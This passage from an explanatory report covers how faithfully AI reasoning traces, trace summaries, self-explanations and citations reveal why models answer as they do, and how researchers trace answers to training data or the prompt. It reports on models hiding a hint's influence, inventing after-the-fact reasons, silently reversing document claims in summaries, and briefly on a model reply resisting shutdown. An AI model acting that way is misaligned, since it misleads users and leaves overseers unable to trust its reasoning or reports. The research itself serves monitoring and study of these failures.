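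They also measured how much of a clue's influence passes through the trace. Let p be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer. The old trace is the one the model wrote without the clue, and the new trace is the one it wrote with it:

direct effect = p(clue, old trace) − p(no clue, old trace)

indirect effect = p(no clue, new trace) − p(no clue, old trace)

Suppose, for example, that p is 0.10 with neither the clue nor the new trace, 0.25 with only the clue, and 0.50 with only the new trace. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so most of the influence comes through the text. In the actual experiment, the indirect effect of a professor's opinion was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though none of the traces mentioned the professor. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger.

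This shows that a trace can leave out the clue and still affect the answer. But if the new trace argues for C because a professor favoured C, the reader still doesn't know why the model argued for C rather than B, even though the argument did produce the answer. A hint test keeps only the cases in which the answer switched to the clue, so apart from chance switches, the omitted influence is the one that decided the answer. Barez and colleagues' standard allows a trace to leave out minor influences but requires it to include the critical causes, so by that standard the omission is serious.

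Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the clue. When the clue was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one small model after 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning always involved the clue but some traces left it out. But the chance of finding at least one mention can only go up with more traces. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A user normally sees one trace, and would have only a 13% chance of seeing the professor mentioned. The suggestion that short traces are to blame is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the traces without the clue were longer.

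An omission isn't a falsehood, but some traces also contain false statements. The two release dates for one film can't both be true, the "careful examination" never appeared, and the argument that fish raises the risk of cancer was wrong.

### The comparison with people

The blogger nostalgebraist's essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) argues that people leave things out too. A decision can depend on a huge number of factors, some of which the person isn't aware of, and nobody expects an explanation to list them all. The essay also points out that researchers rarely know how a model really reached its answer. The tests therefore settle for an easier question, which is whether the answer depends on anything outside the trace. (The author later withdrew the essay's account of how Turpin and colleagues' experiment worked, but not its overall conclusions.)

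The comparison with people is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, and it counts against Mehta's description of models as choosing not to report. It is a weaker defence of traces. Anthropic compares the clue to a note slipped to a student before an exam, and most teachers would want to know about the note however well the student justified the answer. People's omissions can matter too, which is why doctors and researchers have to declare payments they might not think to mention.

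The essay is more persuasive about the value of reading a trace. Most ways of examining a model's internals produce lists of features that are slow to interpret and miss part of the computation. A trace is in plain language, and the model's extra steps of computation have to pass through it. An engineer who ignored traces because they are sometimes unfaithful would lose the evidence that is easiest to read. But activations may show what the text does not. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes could predict whether a model would use a clue before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace.

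The best-supported criticism is that the measured disclosure rates are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model was right only 36% of the time when it reported that a trace mentioned the clue, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their conclusions held when they repeated their comparisons using only traces that contained none of the clue's words, but a judge this poor could badly distort a reported disclosure rate. Because of these errors, answers that switch by chance, and the different standards that Young compared, nobody can yet say whether a typical model discloses a quarter or three quarters of the clues that decide its answers.

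A user therefore learns more from what a trace mentions than from what it leaves out. If the chatbot's trace refers to the friend who takes both drugs, the user has good reason to ask again without that remark, but the remark may have changed the answer even if the trace doesn't mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise consider traces more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying sound ones.

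## Summaries and explanations written afterwards

Most people who use a chatbot read the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the trace, and never see the kind of trace that a hint test examines. If they are unsure about the answer, they may ask the chatbot to explain it. The answer, the summary and the explanation can each leave out an influence that the trace mentions.

### From the trace to the answer

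Researchers can measure the first loss with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read both its trace and its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a hint test on 12 such models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Young tested each question with six hints, one at a time, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five were sentences or tags, such as a professor's opinion or a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer. The sixth moved the wrong option to the top of the list.

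Where a hint had changed the answer, Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words associated with that hint. Averaged over the models, about 87.5% of traces contained such a word, but only about 28.6% of answers did. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then sorted 10,506 cases from the same experiment by where the words appeared:

| Where the hint's words appeared | Cases | Share |
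|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone reading the traces would therefore have found a sign of the hint in 88% of cases, and someone reading only the answers in 33%. (The 33% is higher than the earlier 28.6% because it pools all the cases, and the two models that followed hints most often also mentioned them most often in their answers.)

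A model can disclose a hint's influence in its reasoning trace but not in its answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest disclosure rate of the 12 models, at 84.9%, yet none of its 819 answers contained a word from the list. The share of trace-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied with the type of hint. Answers often mentioned the professor but rarely disclosed that the model was repeating a supposed earlier answer.

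Keyword matching is a weak way to measure any of this. It counts bare mentions and misses paraphrases. The lists also included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation". A trace thousands of tokens long can easily contain one of these by accident, while a short answer is much less likely to, so the method may well exaggerate the gap. Young calls the rates approximate.

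Many of the answers were also just a letter, because the prompt had told the models to select exactly one option. An answer of "C" alone can't mention a professor. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that bare letters were the dominant pattern among the models with the largest gaps. For those models, the 55.4% partly reflects how short the answers were. Young describes the omissions as suppression and quotes a GPT-OSS-120B trace that includes a plan not to state that option D is false, "to avoid confusion". That line comes from a single trace and concerns whether the option is true, not where the answer came from.

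Some answers left out the hint and, worse, gave a reason that was not in the trace. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 received a hint that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on a catheter. Its trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its answer nevertheless endorsed the hinted option, with the new argument that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which has fewer minerals to form deposits. A user who saw only the answer would have read a medical reason that the model supplied after choosing the option. Young does not report how often this happened, though that number matters more than the 55.4%.

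Young suggests that training is responsible, because developers often reward reasoning models only for correct final answers. Neither study tested this hypothesis. It could explain the large differences between models, since developers train them differently, but those differences could also arise because some models tend to write longer answers than others.

### What the companies show

Users of the leading closed models can't compare the answer with the trace at all. OpenAI does not release the raw trace through its API, the interface developers use to build products on its models. Developers can request a summary, but some must first verify their organisation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes the text developers receive as "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get an empty field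 unless they request it. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers using the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models also get only summaries. It describes the thinking models as producing these summaries and does not mention a separate summariser. The summary can be empty if the model did little reasoning.

Anthropic used to show users more of its models' reasoning. In a forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one participant quotes its 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which said that a smaller model summarised only the longest reasoning traces, around 5% of them, and that users saw the rest in full. The documents for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 dropped this statement. The participants disagreed about whether newer Claude models display the trace itself or a summary. One thought the text read too naturally to be a summary, and another thought it appeared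 too quickly to be one.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives the company's fullest reasons for hiding traces from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor traces for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that this requires developers not to train the model to write traces that please users or comply with policy. Without that training, a trace may contain things the company doesn't want users to see. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as reasons. It said it would try to make up for the loss by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, though these are unlikely to include a friend's remark about warfarin.

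The stated reasons have varied since then. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* mentions only safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, a representative said the raw trace stayed hidden because it is hard to understand. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse but does not specify what kind.

Monitoring is a good reason to leave traces untrained, and hiding them removes a temptation to tidy them up, but this doesn't explain why independent researchers shouldn't read them. Competition does explain it, because a rival can train its own model on another company's traces, which is called distillation. OpenAI cites safeguards against distillation when it explains why it restricts the reuse of encrypted reasoning. OpenAI also can't consider every raw trace too dangerous or confusing to release,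 because it lets developers show those of its open-weight model. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return that model's full trace, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

### How much a summary loses

Nobody has published a good measurement of how accurately these summaries represent the traces. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 post from the Social Science Research Council, complained that no tools existed for assessing this. Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but its guide gives no figures. Google recommends thought summaries to developers as a way to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion", but nobody has shown that the summaries reveal this.

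*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a security study, comes closest to measuring how accurately summaries reflect hidden reasoning. Researchers recovered hidden traces from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. For Claude, they recovered about five times as much reasoning as the summaries displayed. Length alone is weak evidence about accuracy because traces repeat themselves, so the researchers also compared summaries with nearly complete traces for competition mathematics problems, 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used language models to find suspicious differences, then read every pair themselves. The flaws they found were consistent with a weaker model summarising the work of a stronger one. The sample is too small and covers too narrow a range of problems to provide an error rate for health or legal questions.

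In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The competition took place in 2025, so the model may have learned some answers in training. A summary that described only the derivation could be correct in every line and still hide that the answer came first.

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how hard it is to check a summary from outside. The prompt asks for the capital of France. The summary includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, because Paris is known for its history and art, but the reply is a single plain sentence naming Paris. The model may have had this idea in its trace and then dropped it, or the summariser may have made it up. A reader who has only the summary and the reply can't tell which.

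A better test would plant hints, select the traces that mention them, and count how many of the summaries still do. Only the companies have large numbers of traces and their summaries. Outsiders could run the test on an open-weight model with their own summariser, but the result would not show how well a company's summariser performs. Without that figure, hint tests on closed models are also hard to interpret. Suppose the trace mentions a hint in 60% of cases and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions. An outsider would find the hint in 42% of the summaries, and could not tell how often it was missing from the others because the trace never mentioned it and how often because the summary left it out.

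### Asking the model why

A user can ask the model "Why did you say that?", and the model then generates a new text from the conversation so far. Its attention can draw on activations from earlier tokens, so part of the original computation may still be available. But the model doesn't have to use those activations, and it can usually find a believable reason in the conversation or in what it learned about how people explain things. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 seems to have been produced this way. The Jacobian lens experiments also suggest that only a small part of a model's internal state is in a form it can report.

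A model asked to explain an earlier answer may not have the reasoning trace for it. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 received the earlier questions and answers in a conversation but not the earlier reasoning, so they had to explain their last answer without it. GPT-5.6 models receive the earlier reasoning by default. On several newer Claude models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused, because Anthropic treats it as an attempt to extract the trace.

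Self-explanations would be more useful if a model had information about itself that an outside observer could not work out. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a model to predict features of its own behaviour, such as the second character of the reply it would give to a certain prompt. The researchers then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions also shifted towards the new behaviour.

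The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. A modest explanation for it is that the model works out internally what it would say and then reports one feature of the result. That is a kind of self-knowledge, but the model could have it without knowing why it would give that answer. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models actually assigned. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. Song and colleagues had not trained the models to predict their own responses, which may explain some of the difference in results.

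*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) more directly addressed why models choose as they do. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights. For a flat, natural light might count for a lot and noise for very little. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, the answers fairly closely matched the weights implied by their choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have produced these answers by repeating what people usually say about flats.

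Further training on accurate reports made them better still, and the improvement carried over to decisions the researchers had not trained. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe their internal features and to state how much parts of the input affected the output. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Both experiments required correct explanations to train on, which nobody has for an ordinary answer about warfarin.

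In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's internal state while the model was answering a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

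In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked, as a puzzled user might, whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, it more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. The conversation was identical in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations when deciding whether it had meant the word. A model may thus have some access to whether it intended an output without having access to the reason.

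### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers can seldom check an explanation against the model's internals, but they can check whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions, however sensible it sounded. The test has four steps:

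1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers write related questions to which the explanation implies an answer.
3. A reader uses the explanation to predict what the model will say to each.
4. The model answers them, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implied an answer

If an explanation implies answers to ten related questions and the model gives eight of those answers, the explanation's precision is 0.8. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and that the explanations people rated more convincing were not more precise. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness, which Chen and colleagues measured using the models' behaviour.

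Precision can flatter an explanation, because a reader may predict many answers without it. Almost anyone would expect a chatbot to advise a warfarin user against taking a whole packet of ibuprofen. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much an explanation improves the predictions, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

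An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% achieves 20% of the possible gain (0.06 / 0.30). Across 18 recent models, explanations achieved between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were badly misleading.

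These results are among the most encouraging for self-explanation, though a good score still depends on which questions the researchers change. If the chatbot says it advised against ibuprofen because of bleeding, a reader will expect it to advise against naproxen, a similar painkiller, and will probably be right. The explanation would pass that test even if the answer also depended on a friend's remark included in the question. Researchers would discover the omission only by removing the remark, which they wouldn't think to do unless they already suspected it had an effect.

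Predictions also fail when the model gives inconsistent answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined training that makes models write shorter traces. Faithfulness mostly fell, mainly because the models' final outputs had become less consistent, not because the traces had lost information. If a chatbot advises against ibuprofen on one try and allows it on the next, even an accurate account of the first answer is a poor basis for predicting the second.

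## Finding whether an answer came from training, the prompt or a document

Even an accurate explanation of why the chatbot advised against ibuprofen may not reveal where it got the information. The weights don't record what the model learned from each text, because each batch of training text changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts and later batches change the same ones again. When the model combines what it learned with the prompt, the resulting activations are not labeled by source.

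Researchers ask whether the answer would have been different without a particular text. If the text is in the prompt, they can delete it and run the model again. If it is in the training data, they would have to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive for a large model. Most researchers who trace answers to training data therefore try to estimate the result of retraining.

### Influence functions

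The best-known estimate is the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made it practical for language models with up to 52 billion weights. It estimates how a quantity f, such as the log-probability of the chatbot's answer, would change if a document d counted slightly more in training:

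influence of d on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

- ∇L(d) lists how much the model's error on the document would change for a small increase in each weight.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's push on the weights into the shift that would remain after the other training texts had pushed back.
- ∇f lists how much a small increase in each weight would change f.

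Suppose a model has only one weight, and increasing it reduces the error on a warfarin leaflet at a rate of 2, so ∇L is −2. If H is 4 and ∇f is 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. With a million training texts, one extra copy of the leaflet would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 1.5 millionths.

A real model has billions of weights, and H has a row and a column for each. With 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. They also left out the attention weights.

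The calculation still requires the gradient of the loss, ∇L, for every document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. Both teams therefore searched only part of the data and may have missed the most influential texts.

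Unlike retraining, the estimates describe only a small adjustment to the finished model, so they could miss a document that mattered because it changed how the model learned early in training.

### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts, and that larger models drew on texts with less obvious connections to the answer. In one test, they traced a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

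Surprisingly, a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A leaflet that mentioned bleeding before warfarin might therefore have almost no influence when the prompt mentions warfarin and the answer mentions bleeding.

Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematics problems. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, then searched the top 500 for the answers. They found the answers to factual questions 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They found the answer to a mathematics problem only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

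The answers to many of the mathematical steps were in the sample but had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included formulas or code for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which was not true of most factual questions.

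Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents that their sample missed. They consider this unlikely for arithmetic as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and the high rankings of the slope formulas support their view. If they are right, some answers have no source document in the usual sense. A rule about warfarin and ibuprofen might trace back to particular pages, but advice that the model derived for a patient on five medicines probably would not.

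### Checking the estimates

These findings depend on how accurate the estimates are. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether training had settled and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour.

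*MAGIC* (2025) introduced a more exact way to trace each document's effect back through every step of training. To test it, the researchers removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small open model, and retrained it. The predicted and measured errors had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. However, fine-tuning is a short final stage of training, and most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

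The method also takes a lot of computation when researchers want to trace many answers separately. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by treating the scores for all documents and all answers as one large table and estimating that table from a limited number of calculations.

Even an accurate score applies only to one training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which used the MAGIC method to study how advocates' edits to Wikipedia affect a model's values, warns that a document's score depends on the order of the training documents. The same document could matter a lot in one run and little in another.

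*DATE-LM* (2025) tested rankings more directly. The researchers planted false facts in training data, for example by changing Italy to Canada, and ranked the training examples by their apparent influence on the model's false answers. They then removed the top ten examples for each subject and retrained the model. This reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. The result is good evidence that the rankings found real causes, although planted falsehoods are easier to trace than common facts because few other texts repeat them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that attribution gets worse when the training data contains redundant texts or distractors. If thousands of pages warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer.

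### Matching the words

Searching for training texts that resemble the answer takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. A sorted index lets it search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

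In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tracing tool OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training data, and the user could open the original web page and judge whether to believe it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching page as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the fact from other pages, and the matching page may be wrong.

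Matching can also miss the real source. Some of the influential documents Ruis and colleagues found gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English words would not have found them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks it into short fragments that match many files, and OLMoTrace then no longer ranks the real source first.

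*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the passages that state a fact are the ones that affect the model. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and developed an influence method, TrackStar, that could search all the training data. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient (the ∇L in the formula above) to about 65,000 numbers and stores the result for later questions. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

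BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the answer rose. It rose more with TrackStar's passages, some of which did not state the fact but mentioned common names or the same kind of relation. The two sets of passages became more alike as models grew larger and trained on more text, so the difference may be smaller in today's leading models.

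Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared BM25, a text-search method, with influence functions on 100,000 documents. For a small OLMo model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average. Chance would give about 0.1%, so similarity is informative, but it misses most of the texts that the influence function scores highest. Anders and colleagues suggest using text search to find candidates and influence to rank them. This would save much computation, because influence scores for one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, but it would miss any influential text that doesn't resemble the answer.

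### Removing parts of the prompt

Tracing an answer to the prompt is easier, because researchers can change the prompt and run the same model again. In the simplest method, called leave-one-out, they remove one page or sentence at a time and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls.

This can fail badly when two pages contain the same information. Suppose the chatbot has fetched a health service's page and a journal article, and both warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin. These are invented probabilities that the chatbot gives the same warning:

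| Pages in the prompt | Probability of the warning |
|---|---|
| Both pages | 0.95 |
| Health service's page only | 0.95 |
| Journal article only | 0.95 |
| Neither page | 0.20 |

Removing either page alone doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.75, which shows that the pages matter. Leave-one-out misses their effect because either page can make up for the loss of the other.

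The solution is to remove pages in random combinations and compare averages. With the health service's page in the prompt, the average probability is (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95. Without it, the average is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575. The page's score is the difference, 0.375, and the journal article gets the same score.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this idea to long prompts in three steps:

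1. They make many copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of its sentences removed, and record the probability of the original answer for each copy.
2. They fit a formula that predicts this probability (converted to log-odds) by adding up a score for each sentence still present.
3. They push most of the scores to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. The method predicted the effects of removing parts of the prompt better than attention weights or similarity of meaning did. When prompts contained a malicious instruction, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. In the warfarin chat, it might detect the influence of a friend's story in an old email even if the story never appeared in the reasoning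 trace.

Because the formula adds up scores, it can't represent the fact that either page alone is enough. A simple additive formula fitted to the four probabilities predicts 0.39 with neither page, when the actual value is 0.20, and 1.14 with both, which is impossible. Using log-odds prevents impossible values but doesn't fix the mismatch. The scores are still useful for finding both pages, but less useful for predicting exactly what happens when the pages are removed.

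*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) showed how to estimate every leave-one-out result. The number of runs needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds if the model responds smoothly enough when parts of the text are only partly hidden, and the paper's tests on a small Llama model were consistent with this. But even an exact leave-one-out result would be zero for both warfarin pages. The method can also remove predefined groups of tokens, but that would solve the problem only if someone already knew to group the two pages.

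If the model has already copied the warning from a page into its reasoning trace, deleting the page but keeping the trace may not change the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that existing methods often count only the prompt's direct influence on each token. It proposes a graph of influences between pieces of text, which can show the warning's path from the page through the trace to the answer.

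### When the model already knows the fact

Suppose the model had also learned the warning in training and would give it with a probability of 0.94 even without the pages. Removing both pages would lower the probability by 0.01, and each page's average score would fall from 0.375 to 0.005, even though the text of the pages would be the same.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score correct when the model answers from memory. But Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a low score can also mean the page was irrelevant. A system that discards low-scoring pages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

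Researchers tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on three open models. They trained the models further on one set of cybersecurity documents and held back another. Each question came with three passages from each set, and the methods had to separate the passages the models had trained on from the new ones. The best score was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest, although the passages were the same.

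Judging the methods by the 0.52 is a little unfair, because their designers never meant them to label passages this way, and Trinh and colleagues had to add their own rules for turning scores into labels. The labels also record which documents were in the extra training, not whether the model answered from memory, and the models may have seen some of the "new" material in their original training. Still, the basic problem is hard to avoid, because deleting a page from the prompt does not delete the same information from the model's weights.

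### When memory and document disagree

Researchers can test whether an answer came from training or a document by changing what the document claims. If a leaflet contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer shows which one the model used. The rigged code tool described earlier was a test of this kind, and the model gave its own result instead of the tool's.

In October, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 versions of various models to summarise each document, and another model judged whether the summary was faithful to the document. A summary could add a separate disclaimer and still count as faithful.

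Every model summarised documents less faithfully when they contradicted its beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised 69.6% of these documents faithfully when it answered directly, but only 54.3% when prompted to reason in writing first. It was faithful to about 95% of the documents that agreed with its beliefs either way, so it could evidently do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, partly because it often described the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

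Besides silent reversals, Zahraei and colleagues included in the other 45.7% of Llama's summaries refusals, hedges such as "claims" in place of "confirmed", and labels such as "debunked". A reader would notice many of these. Models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet often refused and rarely reversed a claim silently, but one large version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed 46.9% of the documents that touched on safety or social bias.

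When a model corrects a document's error in its summary, readers can't easily tell where the claim came from. If a user pastes in a leaflet that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and the model summarizes it as warning against the combination, the user gets good medical advice but a false account of the leaflet. The warning came from training, but the reasoning trace may not reveal that. GPT-4o's traces for such summaries usually covered structure or style, and never whether the claim was true.

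Much of the effect seems to come from training on preferences, in which developers show a model pairs of replies and reward the one that people or another model preferred. Before this stage, Tulu 3 was faithful to 90.9% of the safety-related documents and silently reversed 6.2%. Afterwards it was faithful to 36.3%. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated this stage on a smaller model with faithful summaries as the preferred replies, the gap in faithfulness between agreeing and contradicting documents fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Telling models to be faithful helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse.

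The documents were artificial, and each presented its claim as the conclusion of a major study. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses were silent reversals, and hedging was the main failure. Written reasoning did not make summaries of these posts less faithful. Depending on the model, 37.2% to 45.7% of direct summaries were unfaithful, compared with 16.8% to 41.8% of those written after reasoning. Models therefore also tend to alter ordinary documents, but written reasoning may not make this worse.

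### What outsiders can test

Most of these methods are out of reach for someone who can only send prompts to a closed model:

| Method | What it requires | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | No |
| Word-for-word matching | Full training data | No |
| Fast leave-one-out estimates | Gradients, and so the weights | No |
| Random removals scored by probability | Control of the prompt and the probability of a given answer | Only if the company provides these probabilities |
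| Removals or altered documents judged by the reply | Control of the prompt | Yes |

The companies could run the first two on their own models, and Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any developer that has its model's full training data. An outsider could search the web for phrases from an answer, but the web today is not the same as the data the model was trained on.

Altering documents is the most useful test for outsiders, and Zahraei and colleagues used it on Claude and GPT-4o. Outsiders can also roughly test the effect of removing a page by asking the same question many times with and without it and counting how often the advice changes. With 100 tries and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a fall from 95% to 20% but not from 95% to 93%.

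Outsiders can do this only with text they control. They can't remove a company's hidden instructions from its chatbot, and they may not know everything the chatbot has fetched. If the warning still appears after they remove every page, this shows that the model can produce it without the pages, but not whether the model relied on the pages when it had them.

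## What citations show about an answer's basis

Users rely on the links beside a chatbot's answer to see where it came from, since few will ask the same question a hundred times to find out whether a web page changed the answer. How well the links show each sentence's source depends partly on how the system attached them.

### How a link gets into an answer

A chatbot that cites web pages typically works in four steps:

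1. Software searches the web or a store of documents for pages related to the question.
2. It selects passages from those pages and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. The model or a separate program attaches links to the sentences.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write an answer first and then search for pages to support it. Those citations can't show how the model reached its answer, because it didn't have the pages when it wrote. Other systems retrieve passages before writing but still choose the citations in a separate search afterwards.

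Developers can also have the model write citation markers as part of its answer. A marker such as "[2]" may then reflect the passage that the model drew on, but the model may also have chosen passage 2 only because it resembles the sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that a cited document influenced the sentence.

The links are also an incomplete record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to research that distinguishes the pages chatbots apparently visited from the pages they cited. When asked the warfarin question, a chatbot might read ten pages and cite only the two that agree with its answer.

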